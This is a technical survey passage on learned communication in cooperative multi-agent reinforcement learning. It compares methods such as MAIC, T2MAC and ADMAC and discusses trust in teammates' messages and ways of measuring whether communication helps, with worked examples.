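Yuan and colleagues compared MAIC with QMIX, NDQ and TMC in three settings, with five runs each. In the foraging game, four agents on a 10 × 10 grid have 50 steps to collect two portions of food. Each agent and each portion has a level, and agents can lift a portion together only if their levels add up to at least the portion's level. Each agent can see two cells in each direction. MAIC's average return came close to the maximum of 1 after 0.8 million training steps, sooner than any other method. TMC did better than QMIX, and NDQ performed poorly.

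In the Hallway task, three agents start at random points in corridors 2, 6 and 10 cells long, and each sees only its own position. They win if all three reach the goal at the same moment, and the episode ends in failure if one arrives early. MAIC solved this task. QMIX and TMC almost always failed, while NDQ found a working strategy in a few runs. NDQ had won every episode of an easier version with two agents in four-cell corridors, so the third agent and the uneven corridors made the task much harder for it.

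TMC's failure shows the limits of broadcasting advice. An agent waiting next to the goal needs a teammate far down the corridor to keep moving and a teammate also next to the goal to stay, but TMC's message pushes both towards the same action. MAIC and NDQ can both send each teammate a different message, so separate messages do not explain all of MAIC's lead.

The StarCraft test covered 13 battles, seven from the hardest category, and also compared MAIC with QPLEX, which uses no messages but has a more flexible mixing network. At the end of training, MAIC's average win rate was nearly 20 percentage points above the others'. It was the best method in up to 10 of the 13 battles and did worse than QPLEX and other methods in three. That count of 10 includes leads as small as 0.1 points, so the average is more informative. QPLEX learned faster during the first half million steps. NDQ failed in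 battles with many units, such as 27 Marines against 30, and Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of processing so many messages.

All methods trained for 2 million steps, while NDQ's own StarCraft experiments ran for 20 million, so the comparison measures how fast the methods learn as well as how good they become. The result still matters, because faster learning is the main advantage that Yuan and colleagues expect from addition. But the comparison doesn't show whether the informative methods would catch up with more training.

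The win rates are also hard to compare with those in other papers. *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that quite simple algorithms can solve the standard StarCraft battles, and that MAIC's set-up is harder because its time limits are shorter. LAMDA-RL, the research group that maintains MAIC's code, warns that results from the game version it uses (4.6.2) do not always match those from version 4.10.

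### Which parts of MAIC matter

Yuan and colleagues ran the ablations on two battles. In MMM2, mixed infantry units with medical support fight a stronger force of the same kind. In the other battle, 2 Colossi fight 64 Zerglings.

| Version | What is different | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MAIC-FC | Separate messages, but equal weights for all recipients | Better than everything except full MAIC |
| MAIC-NC | No teammate model, and the same message for everyone | About the same as QMIX |
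| QMIX-LARGE | No messages, but about as many parameters as MAIC | No real improvement on QMIX, and worse than QMIX in MMM2 |

The large version of QMIX rules out network size as the explanation for MAIC's advantage. Results from the other two versions suggest that most of the gain comes from separate messages and a smaller part from the learned weights. Adding messages to action values seems to contribute little by itself, since MAIC-NC also does this.

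Yuan and colleagues go too far in concluding that communication without such targeting makes no sense. VBC and TMC both broadcast their messages and beat QMIX in their own StarCraft tests, which used longer training.

The ablations also don't test the teammate loss, L_m. MAIC-NC removes both the model of each teammate and the ability to send different teammates different messages, so either could explain the drop. None of the three versions keeps the encoder but sets λ_m to 0, which would show whether L_m has any effect. It may have none, since L_m can reach 0 without any information about the teammate.

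In the same two battles, Yuan and colleagues combined MAIC's messages with the mixing networks of VDN, QMIX and QPLEX. Each combination beat the same mixing network without messages, so the benefit does not depend on a particular way of computing the joint value.

### Rewards that agents pay each other

Incentive messages are easy to confuse with incentive rewards. An incentive message changes what a teammate does now without changing the team's reward. Incentive rewards are given during training to change what an agent learns to value, and are not needed afterward.

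*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) describes several such schemes. In social influence, which Jaques and colleagues proposed in 2018, an agent earns extra reward for affecting what other agents do. The algorithm measures this effect by comparing another agent's action probabilities with what they would have been without the influence. LIO, a 2020 method by Yang and colleagues, is one of a group of methods that let agents reward or penalise each other.

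The reward in PIMAEX combines three ways of paying agent j for its effect on every other agent k:

rⱼ = Σₖ [ α · PIⱼₖ + β · PIⱼₖ · rₖ + γ · VIⱼₖ ]

PIⱼₖ is j's influence on k's choice of action, rₖ is k's own reward, and VIⱼₖ is the change in k's expected future reward. One measure of PIⱼₖ is the logarithm of the factor by which j's message raised the probability of the action k took. If a message raises that probability from 0.5 to 1, the influence is log 2, or 0.69. If k then gains 2, the second term adds 1.39β to j's reward, and if k loses 2, it subtracts the same amount. The first term adds 0.69α either way, so on its own it rewards harmful influence as much as helpful influence.

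Kölle and colleagues tested each term separately in a game with four agents. At each step, an agent can consume an item for an immediate reward, or explore, which earns nothing now but can raise production for everyone. The agents also sent each other informative messages. Agents in all three versions earned more in total than agents with curiosity rewards alone. Those in the β version earned the most, while those in the α version explored the most. These results come from three training runs per version on one small game.

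In this game each agent has its own reward, so an agent could do well by leaving the exploring to others. Letting agents reward each other can correct that. A team with a single shared reward does not have this conflict. Its agents may still need help exploring or working out who contributed what, but an extra reward for influence could also pull them away from the team's goal.

An agent can even adjust its action values for another agent's sake without receiving a message or a payment. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, do this in games for two players with separate rewards, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The agent predicts how the other player will respond to each of its actions. It then swaps the roles and uses its own value function to estimate how good the outcome would be for the other player:

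Q_C(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ) + α · Qᵢ(s, γ(aᵢ), aᵢ)

where γ(aᵢ) is the predicted response. With a minus sign in place of the plus, the same formula gives a policy for punishing a player that does not cooperate. The sum looks like MAIC's, but the acting agent computes both terms itself, so no one else can push its choice. The method assumes that both players see the full state and have the same kind of actions.

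### Methods since MAIC

Researchers still use MAIC as a baseline, for example in *MUTE* (2026), which trains agents to stop sending redundant messages. But several prominent designs from 2025 and 2026 have returned to informative messages and focus on how the receiver uses them.

In *M2I2*, Sun, He and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier methods, including MAIC, for concentrating on the sender. In their method, each sender shares only the most important parts of its observation, and the receiver combines the messages through attention. During training, the receiver's network has to reconstruct the full state of the world from the messages and predict the whole team's actions, and the algorithm can check both against the correct answers. They report better results than MAIC and other methods on tasks including Hallway and StarCraft.

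*LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Park and colleagues, 2026) also aims to reconstruct the state, but uses a large language model to design the messages. Given a description of the task and of every number in the observations, the language model writes a program that turns observations into messages. The researchers train a decoder to measure which parts of the state each agent can recover with and without its messages. The language model then revises the program twice, first to fill gaps and then to even out differences between agents. The agents do not need the language model while they act. Unlike MAIC's numbers, the messages have a known meaning. Bae and colleagues report substantial gains over earlier methods.

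Other designs also consider a message's effect on the receiver, as MAIC does, but let the receiver determine how to use the message. In *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), messages are inputs to the receivers' networks, and the senders learn from the errors of the receivers' policies and critics. In *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sending a message is part of the action. Each agent scores every combination of a move and a decision to transmit or stay silent, so it directly compares the value of sending a message with the value of not sending one.

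Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, go furthest in this direction. They train each message to raise the receiver's best action value:

ΔQⱼ(mᵢ) = max Qⱼ(oⱼ, mᵢ, a) − max Qⱼ(oⱼ, ∅, a), each taken over the receiver's actions a

where ∅ is an empty message. This looks like a direct measure of good advice, but a single message can score badly and still be useful. Suppose a door leads to a reward of 20 or a trap that loses 10, with equal probability, and waiting earns nothing. Without a message, the receiver expects 5 from opening the door. If it learns of the trap, it waits, and its best value falls from 5 to 0, so the warning scores −5 although it saved the team 10. If it learns that the door is safe, the score is 15. The average of the two scores is 5, which is the true gain from the information.

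The measure therefore works as an average, and only if the receiver's action values are accurate. A message that made every receiver too optimistic would also score well. Amoh and colleagues guard against this by comparing the values with real rewards. They also found that the network that estimates the values can learn to ignore messages, so they add a penalty for ignoring them. MAIC's addition avoids this problem.

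Amoh and colleagues have their agents choose in order, so that those with the most useful private information commit first and the others respond. The argument that every agent can choose alone no longer applies in the same form. Later agents have to wait, but they can adapt to decisions their teammates have already made. The researchers report rewards four to six times higher than those of other methods on a simulated health-care task, and win rates more than 13% higher in StarCraft.

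## Deciding how far to trust a teammate's message

Suppose that the channel in the button game flips A's bit with probability p, and that left is the correct button with probability q, which is at least 0.5. A still sees and presses the correct button, so the team earns its reward whenever B is right. If B ignores the message, its best policy is to press left every time, which is right with probability q. If B follows the message, it is right with probability 1 − p. Following the message is therefore better only when

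1 − p > q

With q = 0.7 and p = 0.2, B chooses correctly 80% of the time by following the message, compared with 70% by ignoring it. With p = 0.4, B should ignore the message, even though it is correct 60% of the time. A "right" message raises the probability that right is correct from 0.30 to only 0.39, so left is still the better choice. A message that is nearly always wrong can also be useful, because B can do the opposite, which at p = 0.9 is correct 90% of the time.

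To apply this rule, B has to know p. Ordinary training teaches a receiver's network how reliable messages were on average, but not which current messages are false. To identify those, the receiver needs other evidence, such as its own observations, the sender's confidence or the sender's track record.

### T2MAC: confidence that the sender supplies

In *T2MAC*, a message is a list of evidence with one number per action, and each number is zero or positive. Every agent computes one list for its own decision and a separate list for each teammate. Subjective logic, a method of reasoning with uncertain opinions, turns a list e for K actions into a belief bₖ in each action and an overall uncertainty u:

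S = Σ (eₖ + 1), summed over the K actions

bₖ = eₖ / S and u = K / S

The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1, and an agent with no evidence has an uncertainty of 1. The numbers eₖ + 1 also define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of action probabilities is. This distribution narrows as evidence accumulates.

The receiver merges its own beliefs with the sender's by Dempster's rule, which comes from a theory of evidence dating from the 1960s. For agents i and j the rule is

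bₖ = (bᵢₖ bⱼₖ + bᵢₖ uⱼ + bⱼₖ uᵢ) / (1 − C)

u = uᵢ uⱼ / (1 − C)

where C is the conflict, the sum of bᵢₖ bⱼₗ over all pairs of different actions k and l. Dividing by 1 − C discards the conflicting part and scales up the rest so that the total is 1 again.

Suppose there are two actions. The receiver has a little evidence for the first, and the sender has a lot for the second:

| | Belief in action 1 | Belief in action 2 | Uncertainty |
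|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver, evidence (2, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Sender, evidence (0, 18) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Merged | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |

The conflict is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the receiver switches to action 2. The rule printed in *T2MAC* has bⱼₖ uⱼ as its last term instead of bⱼₖ uᵢ. This is apparently a misprint, since with the printed term the merged values in the example would add up to 0.35 instead of 1.

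T2MAC uses the same quantities to decide which links to keep. A link's value is the amount by which the message reduces the receiver's uncertainty. If the value exceeds a fixed threshold, the algorithm labels the link as worth keeping. A selector network learns to predict these labels so that each sender can choose its partners. In the example, the link has a value of 0.41 out of a possible 0.5. Its value and label would be the same even if action 2 had a very bad outcome, because neither depends on what happens next.

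The reason becomes clearer when the rule is rewritten in terms of evidence:

merged eₖ = eᵢₖ + eⱼₖ + eᵢₖ eⱼₖ / K

Uncertainty here means a shortage of evidence. Evidence can only grow, so any message that contains some evidence lowers the receiver's uncertainty, whether the message is right or wrong. This is true even if the message contradicts the receiver's own evidence. If the receiver has evidence of (18, 0) and the sender has (0, 18), the merged beliefs are 0.47 each and the uncertainty falls from 0.10 to 0.05. The receiver counts as more certain than before, even though its evidence no longer favors either action.

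Training does push senders to be accurate. The team's error also trains the network that produces the evidence, so training would correct a sender that was often confident and wrong. The sender's confidence then reflects how reliable its evidence was during training. If its camera breaks afterwards, it may keep reporting the same high confidence.

The receiver has little protection against this, because the merging rule has no learned parameters and a message can carry any amount of evidence. The rewritten rule is close to MAIC's plain addition, with a bonus for actions that both agents support. In both methods, a sender gains influence by sending larger numbers.

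### The objection to Dempster's rule

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known objection to Dempster's rule, an example with two doctors, in 1979. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. A second doctor is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. They agree only that a tumour is unlikely. The conflict is 0.9999, and once the rule discards it, the belief in a tumour is 1.

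T2MAC largely avoids this extreme result because its agents always keep some uncertainty, whereas Zadeh's doctors have none. If two agents with three possible actions split their evidence in the doctors' proportions, the shared action would have the highest merged belief only if each agent had at least about 29,000 units of evidence. With 100 units each, the merged belief in the shared action is about 1%.

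The milder form of the objection does apply, because the merged belief does not record how much conflict the rule discarded. An agent therefore cannot tell a well-supported belief from one formed despite serious disagreement. A receiver that kept the value of C could treat high conflict as a warning and look again before acting.

Dempster's rule also assumes that its sources are independent. If two agents each have evidence of (4, 0), the merged evidence is (16, 0) and the uncertainty falls from 0.33 to 0.11. That drop is reasonable if the agents saw different things, but if both saw the same enemy, the second message adds nothing new and the receiver becomes overconfident. This will often happen when teammates stand close together.

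### What the T2MAC experiments test

The ablations in *T2MAC* use one StarCraft battle, in which an Overseer and ten Banelings must find and destroy a single Roach. Plain QMIX did worst. Adding the Dirichlet distribution without messages improved the result, letting all agents exchange evidence brought a sizeable further gain, and letting agents select their partners improved it again. Merging by evidence also beat a CommNet-style sum and TarMAC's attention in the same battle.

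On its other tasks, T2MAC did better than TarMAC, MAIC and SMS in almost every setting. On the harder versions of Hallway, it only matched MASIA, a method in which agents learn to reconstruct the global state from their messages. T2MAC also sent fewer messages than the other methods (see "Measuring whether communication improves coordination").

These results support merging evidence and choosing partners as ways to improve teamwork. They only weakly support calling the method "trusted", as its full name does, because every sender was a trained teammate with working sensors and an intact channel. No experiment included a sender that was confident but wrong for reasons not covered in training.

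### ADMAC: checking a message against one's own observations

In *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) let the receiver decide how far to trust a message. In their example, an agent in a search task receives a message placing the target at coordinates (1, 1). If the agent has already searched that spot and found nothing, it can conclude that the message is false.

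In their method, ADMAC, the receiver computes a list of preferences with one number per action. Part of the list comes from its own memory h, and each message m adds to it:

v = f_own(h) + Σⱼ wⱼ · f_msg(o, mⱼ), summed over the messages received

where o is the receiver's current observation and wⱼ is a reliability weight between 0 and 1. A softmax turns v into the probabilities of the actions.

This sum resembles MAIC's, but in ADMAC the receiver's own network computes what each message implies for its actions, so the implication can depend on what the receiver sees. In the button game with two bits, ADMAC's additions can be right in all four cases, while MAIC's cannot.

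Keeping the messages separate also makes the weights easy to interpret. Suppose the receiver's own preferences for two actions are (1, 0) and a message adds (0, 3). With a weight of 1, the receiver takes the second action with probability 0.88. With a weight of 0.2 the probability is 0.40, and without the message it is 0.27. Yu and colleagues prove that raising a message's weight always makes the action with the highest value in that message more likely and the action with the lowest value less likely. Unlike TarMAC's attention weights, the reliability weights do not have to add up to 1, so a receiver can reject every message at once.

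A second network, the reliability estimator, computes each weight from the receiver's memory, its observation and the message. The algorithm trains this network on messages labelled reliable or unreliable. To label them, it first finds the receiver's best action, the one the receiver would most probably take if nobody had tampered with any message. A message counts as reliable if it adds more to that action than it adds on average across all actions. For example, a message that adds 0.6, 0.1 and −0.1 to three actions adds 0.2 on average, so it is reliable if the first action is best and unreliable if the second is.

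A message thus counts as reliable if it favours the best action, even if it has been tampered with, while a genuine message that favours another action does not. The "best" action is whatever the trained agent would do, so the labels are only as good as its policy.

Training has three stages:

1. The agents learn their task and their messages without any attacks, with all weights set to 1.
2. The trained agents play further episodes while the algorithm replaces some messages with random numbers and others with numbers chosen to make the best action less likely. It labels each message and stores about 300,000 examples.
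3. The reliability estimator learns to predict the labels.

Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC on three tasks with five agents each. In Food Collector, agents broadcast the coordinates of food that a teammate needs. Predator Prey is the search game from the IC3Net experiments. In Treasure Hunt, each agent knows where its own treasure is but needs a teammate to collect it. They compared ADMAC with TarMAC, which has no defence; a version trained under attack; and AME, which acts on the consensus of random subsets of messages (see "Misleading messages: causes, damage and defences").

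None of the four attacks in the test was among those used to train the estimator:

| Attack | How it changes a message |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 |
| Monte Carlo | Tries ten random messages and keeps the most harmful |
| Fast gradient sign | Moves every number one large step in the harmful direction |
| Projected gradient descent | Takes five smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time |

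ADMAC had the best overall performance, measured by the number of steps the team needed to finish. Training under attack helped against the stronger attacks but made the agents slightly slower when there were no attacks. AME resisted attacks to some extent, but it was slow even with intact messages, because a consensus leaves out anything that only one agent knows. Gaussian noise did the least damage.

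In an ablation with 30% of messages under attack, most of the protection came from the estimator. Adding up separate preferences helped only a little by itself. A hypothetical estimator that classified every message correctly did even better, so the labelling rule seems sound and much of the remaining damage came from misclassified messages.

### A receiver with nothing to check against

ADMAC's estimator cannot help B in the button game, because a true "left" and a false "left" give it identical inputs and so get the same weight. If both buttons are equally likely to be correct, the estimator does best by giving every message a weight equal to the share of reliable messages in its training data. B has no preference of its own, so any weight above zero puts the button named in the message ahead. If B presses that button, it is right with probability 1 − p, the same as without the estimator.

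Giving B a weak view of the buttons may not change this. Suppose B's own observation identifies the correct button with probability r in every round. The opening inequality then applies with r in place of q, so B should always follow the message if 1 − p > r and always follow its own observation otherwise. Comparing the two does not improve B's choice. A check becomes useful when the quality of B's information varies. For example, an agent that has searched some places but not others can reject a message about a place it has searched and accept one about a place it hasn't.

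Yu and colleagues acknowledge that reliability is hard to judge when messages are likely to contain unique information. Those are often the messages a receiver needs most. ADMAC still did well in Treasure Hunt, where agents cannot see each other's treasure. The tampered messages may have looked different from normal ones, so that the estimator could recognise them from the numbers alone. An estimator could not do this in the button game, where a flipped bit looks like any other bit.

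### Trust in behaviour and trust in messages

A receiver that cannot check the current message may still have a record of whether the sender's earlier messages were true. The simplest way to use that record is to count the true and false messages. If eight of a teammate's messages have proved true and two false, the formula behind T2MAC's Dirichlet distribution gives an expected reliability of (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75. These counts come from checked results rather than from numbers the sender supplied.

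Counting requires the receiver to find out afterwards which messages were true. In the button game, the shared reward reveals this, because A always presses the correct button and the team earns nothing only when B is wrong. In a team of twenty, one low reward does not show whose message was false.

Many trust-learning methods avoid this problem by judging how a partner behaves, but a partner's behaviour can be better or worse than its messages. In the button game with errors, A behaves perfectly even if the channel flips half the bits it sends. A robot with a broken wheel may work poorly but still report very accurately what it sees.

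Chen, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *In Trust We Survive*, study trust without any messages. In their method, Emergent Trust Learning, each agent has its own reward and updates a trust value T between −1 and 1 after every step:

ΔT = α s − β d + γ (T̄ − T)

Here s measures how favourable the latest outcome was, d measures harm or unfairness, and T̄ is a long-term average of trust. The three coefficients weight the terms. High trust makes the agent exploit cooperative actions, and unstable trust makes it explore more. The agent does not need to know who caused an outcome, so T is closer to confidence in its situation than to trust in a particular partner.

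In one test, a platform carrying four portions of food descends through a four-floor tower with one agent on each floor. Each agent may take up to two portions, and all survive if each takes one. The agents' floors change at random after each round. Agents with trust learning succeeded more than 90% of the time, while standard Q-learning never reached stable cooperation. Trust learning had the highest success rate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament, although it lost some early rounds to opponents that always defected.

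Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-MARL*, apply trust to simulated motorway traffic, where automated cars and human drivers merge from a slip road. Car i's trust in car j lies between 0 and 1 and changes after each interaction:

Tᵢⱼ ← (1 − α) Tᵢⱼ + α δ

where δ is 1 if j's action helped i reach its goal and 0 if it did not. Trust starts at 0.5, α is 0.6, and car i cooperates if its trust is at least 0.4. Higher trust also gives the rewards of nearby cars more weight in i's own reward.

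With these settings, one unhelpful act lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.2, and one helpful act then raises it to 0.68. Any helpful act leaves trust at 0.6 or more, and any unhelpful act brings it below 0.4 unless it was at its maximum of 1. Whether a car cooperates therefore depends almost entirely on the other car's latest action. Earlier actions affect only how strongly it cooperates.

In the heaviest traffic, with all cars automated, Trust-MARL had a collision rate of 2.5%, compared with 5.2% for fixed rules, about 4% for reinforcement learning without explicit cooperation, and about 3.2% for a trust-based method that did not learn. When the share of automated cars suddenly dropped from 70% to 30%, traffic recovered in 410 seconds with Trust-MARL and 610 seconds with the next best method. It is unclear how much of this is due to trust, because the ablation table is inconsistent with the text.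 The table is labelled as showing improvements over the fixed rules, and the full method has the smallest figures in it, but the text treats the full method as the best version.

The automated cars share their state ten times a second, but their trust in a neighbour depends on how it drives, not on whether its reports are accurate. Pan and colleagues leave deceptive agents to future work.

*Trust-Based Social Learning for Communication (TSLEC) Protocol Evolution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weinberg, 2025) comes closer to trust in messages, because its agents teach each other. Four agents, each with its own goals, negotiate over items such as books and hats. After a better episode than usual, an agent sends its most successful strategies to the others. A learner's trust in a teacher starts at 0.5. It rises by 0.1 if the teacher's reward beat the learner's recent average, and otherwise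 falls by 0.05. An agent normally copies the strategy of its most trusted peer once that trust exceeds 0.7.

The rule builds trust faster than it erodes it, although Weinberg justifies the two rates by saying that trust "builds slowly but erodes quickly". Trust rises on average if the teacher beats the learner's recent average in more than a third of the updates, so the learner will still drift towards full trust in a teacher that fails this test 60% of the time. This may help explain why average trust levelled off at about 0.8 and most pairs of agents ended up trusting each other highly.

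Over 30 runs, agents with teaching needed 52.3 episodes to come within 10% of their final performance, compared with 68.7 for agents that communicated but did not teach. Learners also gained more from teachers with higher trust. Rewards rose by an average of 1.82 after lessons from teachers with trust above 0.8, but by only 0.31 after lessons from teachers with trust below 0.4.

However, the update depends on how much the teacher earned, not on whether its message was true. An agent that negotiated well but taught badly could gain trust for some time. The experiment did not test this, because the agents taught strategies that had worked for them and every message came with the vocabulary needed to decode it.

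### Epistemic Context Learning: judging peers by their earlier answers

For agents built on language models, the track record can consist of the messages themselves. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) study a model that answers a question after seeing several peers' answers. It also sees how the same peers answered earlier questions, usually five. The record does not include the correct answers, so the model has to judge who was right.

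Models that received all this at once learned to ignore the peers' past accuracy. In one test, one of two peers had always been right and the other always wrong. After training, a small model answered 86.5% of mathematics questions correctly when it could see the peers' reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the roles for the final question, so that the reliable peer was wrong and the unreliable one right, accuracy fell only to 81.1%. This suggests that the model was evaluating the current answers and hardly using the peers' history.

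Epistemic Context Learning separates the two steps. In the first, the model receives only the record and writes a profile of the peers. In the second, it receives the profile, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the record. Since the model writes the profile before it receives the new answers, a persuasive argument in those answers cannot influence the profile.

One version of the method also asks the model to name the most reliable peer and rewards correct choices during training. The separation matters for this reward too. When Zhou and colleagues added it to the one-step method, accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 73.0% to 62.2% in the setting where peers gave only their answers. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the current question instead of from the record.

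A harder test used four peers, three of which gave deliberately wrong answers. The table shows how accurately models from 2025 answered 90 general-knowledge questions when the peers showed no reasoning and the profile had no fixed form. Only the Qwen model had extra training for the task.

| Model | Alone | With the method | With the method, roles reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
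| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

The last column shows that the models relied on the record, and it shows the danger of doing so. Gemini 3 Flash did far worse than it would have alone when the peer it trusted was wrong. GPT-5-mini gained less from its peers and lost less when they changed, probably because it kept checking the answers itself. Zhou and colleagues warn that a historically reliable peer may later fail or be compromised.

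Judging a peer's record also takes some knowledge of the subject. The two small Qwen models had more trouble identifying the reliable peer on harder science questions, where they most needed good advice. On 40 such questions, they named the reliable peer only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. The larger models named it at least 85% of the time.

### When a track record misleads

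A receiver that updates its trust slowly keeps following a partner that has just started to fail. Suppose trust follows the Trust-MARL formula, but with δ recording whether a message was true. If trust starts at 1 and α is 0.05, trust falls below a threshold of 0.4 only after 18 false messages in a row. With α = 0.6 it falls below after two, but trust in a partner that is right 80% of the time then drops below the threshold after almost every mistake. The best value of α depends on how often partners change.

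Slow updating also delays the recovery of trust. In the tower experiment, Chen and colleagues forced all agents to be greedy for the first 200 episodes, and the agents then needed about 3,000 episodes to bring their success rate back above 90%. Part of the delay may come from the term that pulls trust towards its long-term average, although the agents also had to unlearn their greedy behaviour.

Early errors can become permanent if a receiver stops listening to partners it distrusts. Suppose a rule drops any partner whose first two messages are both false. A partner that is right 80% of the time has a 4% chance of being dropped. An agent with 19 such partners has a 54% chance of permanently losing at least one good partner. It cannot discover its mistake if it no longer receives that partner's messages.

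Trust gained through early luck can be just as persistent. In *Dynamic Trust-Aware Sparse Communication Topology for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Consensus*, Gou and Liu (2026) describe this risk in their own system, DySCo, in which six language-model agents discuss a question and each listens to only two others per round. Agents that happen to be right in the first rounds gain trust and attract more listeners, leaving fewer for the rest. Gou and Liu suggest that agents occasionally explore by choosing partners regardless of trust. An agent could also receive a distrusted partner's messages without acting on them, which uses bandwidth but lets it notice if the partner improves.

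A third danger is to exclude a partner who alone knows something. DySCo updates its trust in an agent by

T ← λ T + (1 − λ) (ρ V + (1 − ρ) A)

where V is a verifier's score for the agent's reasoning, A is its agreement with the majority, and λ and ρ are numbers between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, an agent that is right against the majority (V = 1, A = 0) earns the same trust as one that is wrong along with the majority (V = 0, A = 1). The agent with unique information gets no credit for it.

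DySCo partly makes up for this by favouring partners whose answers differ from the receiver's own. In a test with an old model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full method solved 84.3% of school mathematics problems. Choosing partners by trust alone gave 81.8%, hardly better than the 80.5% for random partners. Gou and Liu also found that the preference for disagreement and the trust weights both helped, since accuracy fell to 82.1% without the first and 81.5% without the second.

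A reliable teammate's messages can also be useless. Suppose one teammate's reports are right 95% of the time but describe things B can already see, while another's are right 70% of the time about which button is correct. If B can listen to only one of them and picks the more reliable, it has a 50% chance of pressing the correct button, compared with 70% if it had listened to the other.

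## Measuring whether communication improves coordination

To measure how much messages contribute to a team's results, an experimenter has to change only the messages and keep the network size, training tasks and settings the same.

### A test procedure

The following steps separate the effect of messages from other causes:

1. Train the same system without messages. The difference in performance is the gain from having a channel.
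2. Train another team without messages, but with a network as large as the communicating team's. If this team does just as well, the extra parameters explain the gain. QMIX-LARGE served this purpose in the MAIC experiments.
3. Train a team whose agents receive the full state of the world while they act. In principle such agents don't need messages, so their results indicate how much the missing information is worth. If they barely beat the team without messages, the task is a poor test of communication.
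4. Take the trained communicating team and remove its messages without further training. Then restore the messages but shuffle them, so that each agent receives messages from a different episode.
5. Repeat every step with several random seeds and report how much the results vary.

Suppose left is the correct button in 70% of rounds of the button game, and B has learned to press left when no message arrives. B is always right with intact messages and right 70% of the time without them. With shuffled messages, B presses left in 70% of rounds whichever button is correct, so it is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. Shuffling messages lowers B's accuracy more than removing them here, because B follows messages unrelated to the current round instead of always pressing left.

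Removing messages can also give a misleading result, because a network that has never received an empty message may react to one erratically and lower the team's score. Shuffled messages resemble those the receiver was trained on, so they are a better test of whether the content matters.

Training a team without messages and removing messages from a trained team measure different things. If both agents can see the correct button but B has learned to copy A's bit, removing the bit ruins B's choices, even though a team trained without messages would have done well. Messages may also speed up learning and then become unnecessary, in which case removing them from the trained team changes nothing.

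### Signalling and listening

When messages bring no gain, the sender or the receiver may be at fault. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe et al., 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, in which a message depends on what its sender has observed or intends to do, from positive listening, in which a message changes what its receiver believes or does.

One agent can signal without another listening. In the button game, A could send the correct bit in every round while B always presses left, and the team would earn 0.5 on average, the same as without a channel. Such signalling can arise by accident because a network often computes its action and its message from the same internal numbers, so the message varies with the observation even if no agent uses it. Listening without signalling doesn't help either, since the team still earns 0.5 on average if B follows a random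 bit from A.

Some measures of listening rely on recorded play, such as instantaneous coordination, which relates a message to the receiver's behaviour (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*). But if the sender A and the receiver B can both see the correct button, B's presses will match A's bits perfectly even if B ignores them.

Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend interventions, in which the experimenter replaces the message and observes the receiver's response. Their measure, the causal influence of communication (CIC), captures the effect of one agent's message on another agent's next action. One way to calculate such an influence is

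I = Σₘ p(m) Σₐ p(a | m) · log₂( p(a | m) / p(a) )

where p(m) is how often the experimenter sends message m, p(a | m) is the probability that the receiver then takes action a, and p(a) is the average of that probability over all messages. If B ignores the bit, the influence is 0. If B follows it, the influence is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if B always presses the opposite button, and then the team earns nothing.

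High causal influence therefore shows that the receiver is listening, but not that listening helps. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls positive listening "a relatively weak demand", and a receiver could meet it by changing its action very rarely. Measuring reward as well is safer. *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) plots causal influence and also compares the listener with an agent that receives no messages and succeeds half the time.

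### LMAC: designing messages to reveal the state

LMAC, the method of Bae and colleagues in which a large language model writes the message program, has a measure of signalling built into its design. The algorithm first collects 5,000 episodes of the task. A decoder then learns to reconstruct the state of the world from one agent's history and the messages it would have received, and the algorithm repeats the reconstruction with the messages set to zero. For each number s in the state and its estimate ŝ, it records

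χ = 1 if (ŝ − s)² ≤ α, and 0 otherwise

where α is the largest error that still counts as a success. The average of χ over time is the recovery rate. These rates guide the language model's first revision of its program.

The second revision uses the variance of χ across agents. If only half the agents can recover a number, the variance is 0.25. The variance is 0 if all or none of them can, so it makes sense to raise the recovery rates first.

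Bae and colleagues follow this process in the StarCraft task where an Overseer has to guide ten Banelings to a Roach. In the first program, the Overseer sent the Roach's position relative to its own, which is of limited use to a Baneling that does not know where the Overseer is. In a printed sample of the feedback, three Banelings could recover the Overseer's vertical position at least 97% of the time, compared with less than 40% without messages, but its horizontal position only 56% to 65% of the time. Given this feedback, the language model added the Overseer's relative position and recent history to the messages. The final version also included a fixed reference point and the identities of the teammates that each agent could see.

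The recovery rate measures only what a message contains, because the decoder does not choose actions. How much the message affects an agent's actions depends on the agent's own network. In LMAC, the language model determines what the senders transmit. Each receiver has an encoder that compresses its history and messages into 20 numbers, and QMIX computes the action values from those. Extra training tasks train the encoder to keep the information needed to reconstruct the state and to predict which parts of the reconstruction are accurate.

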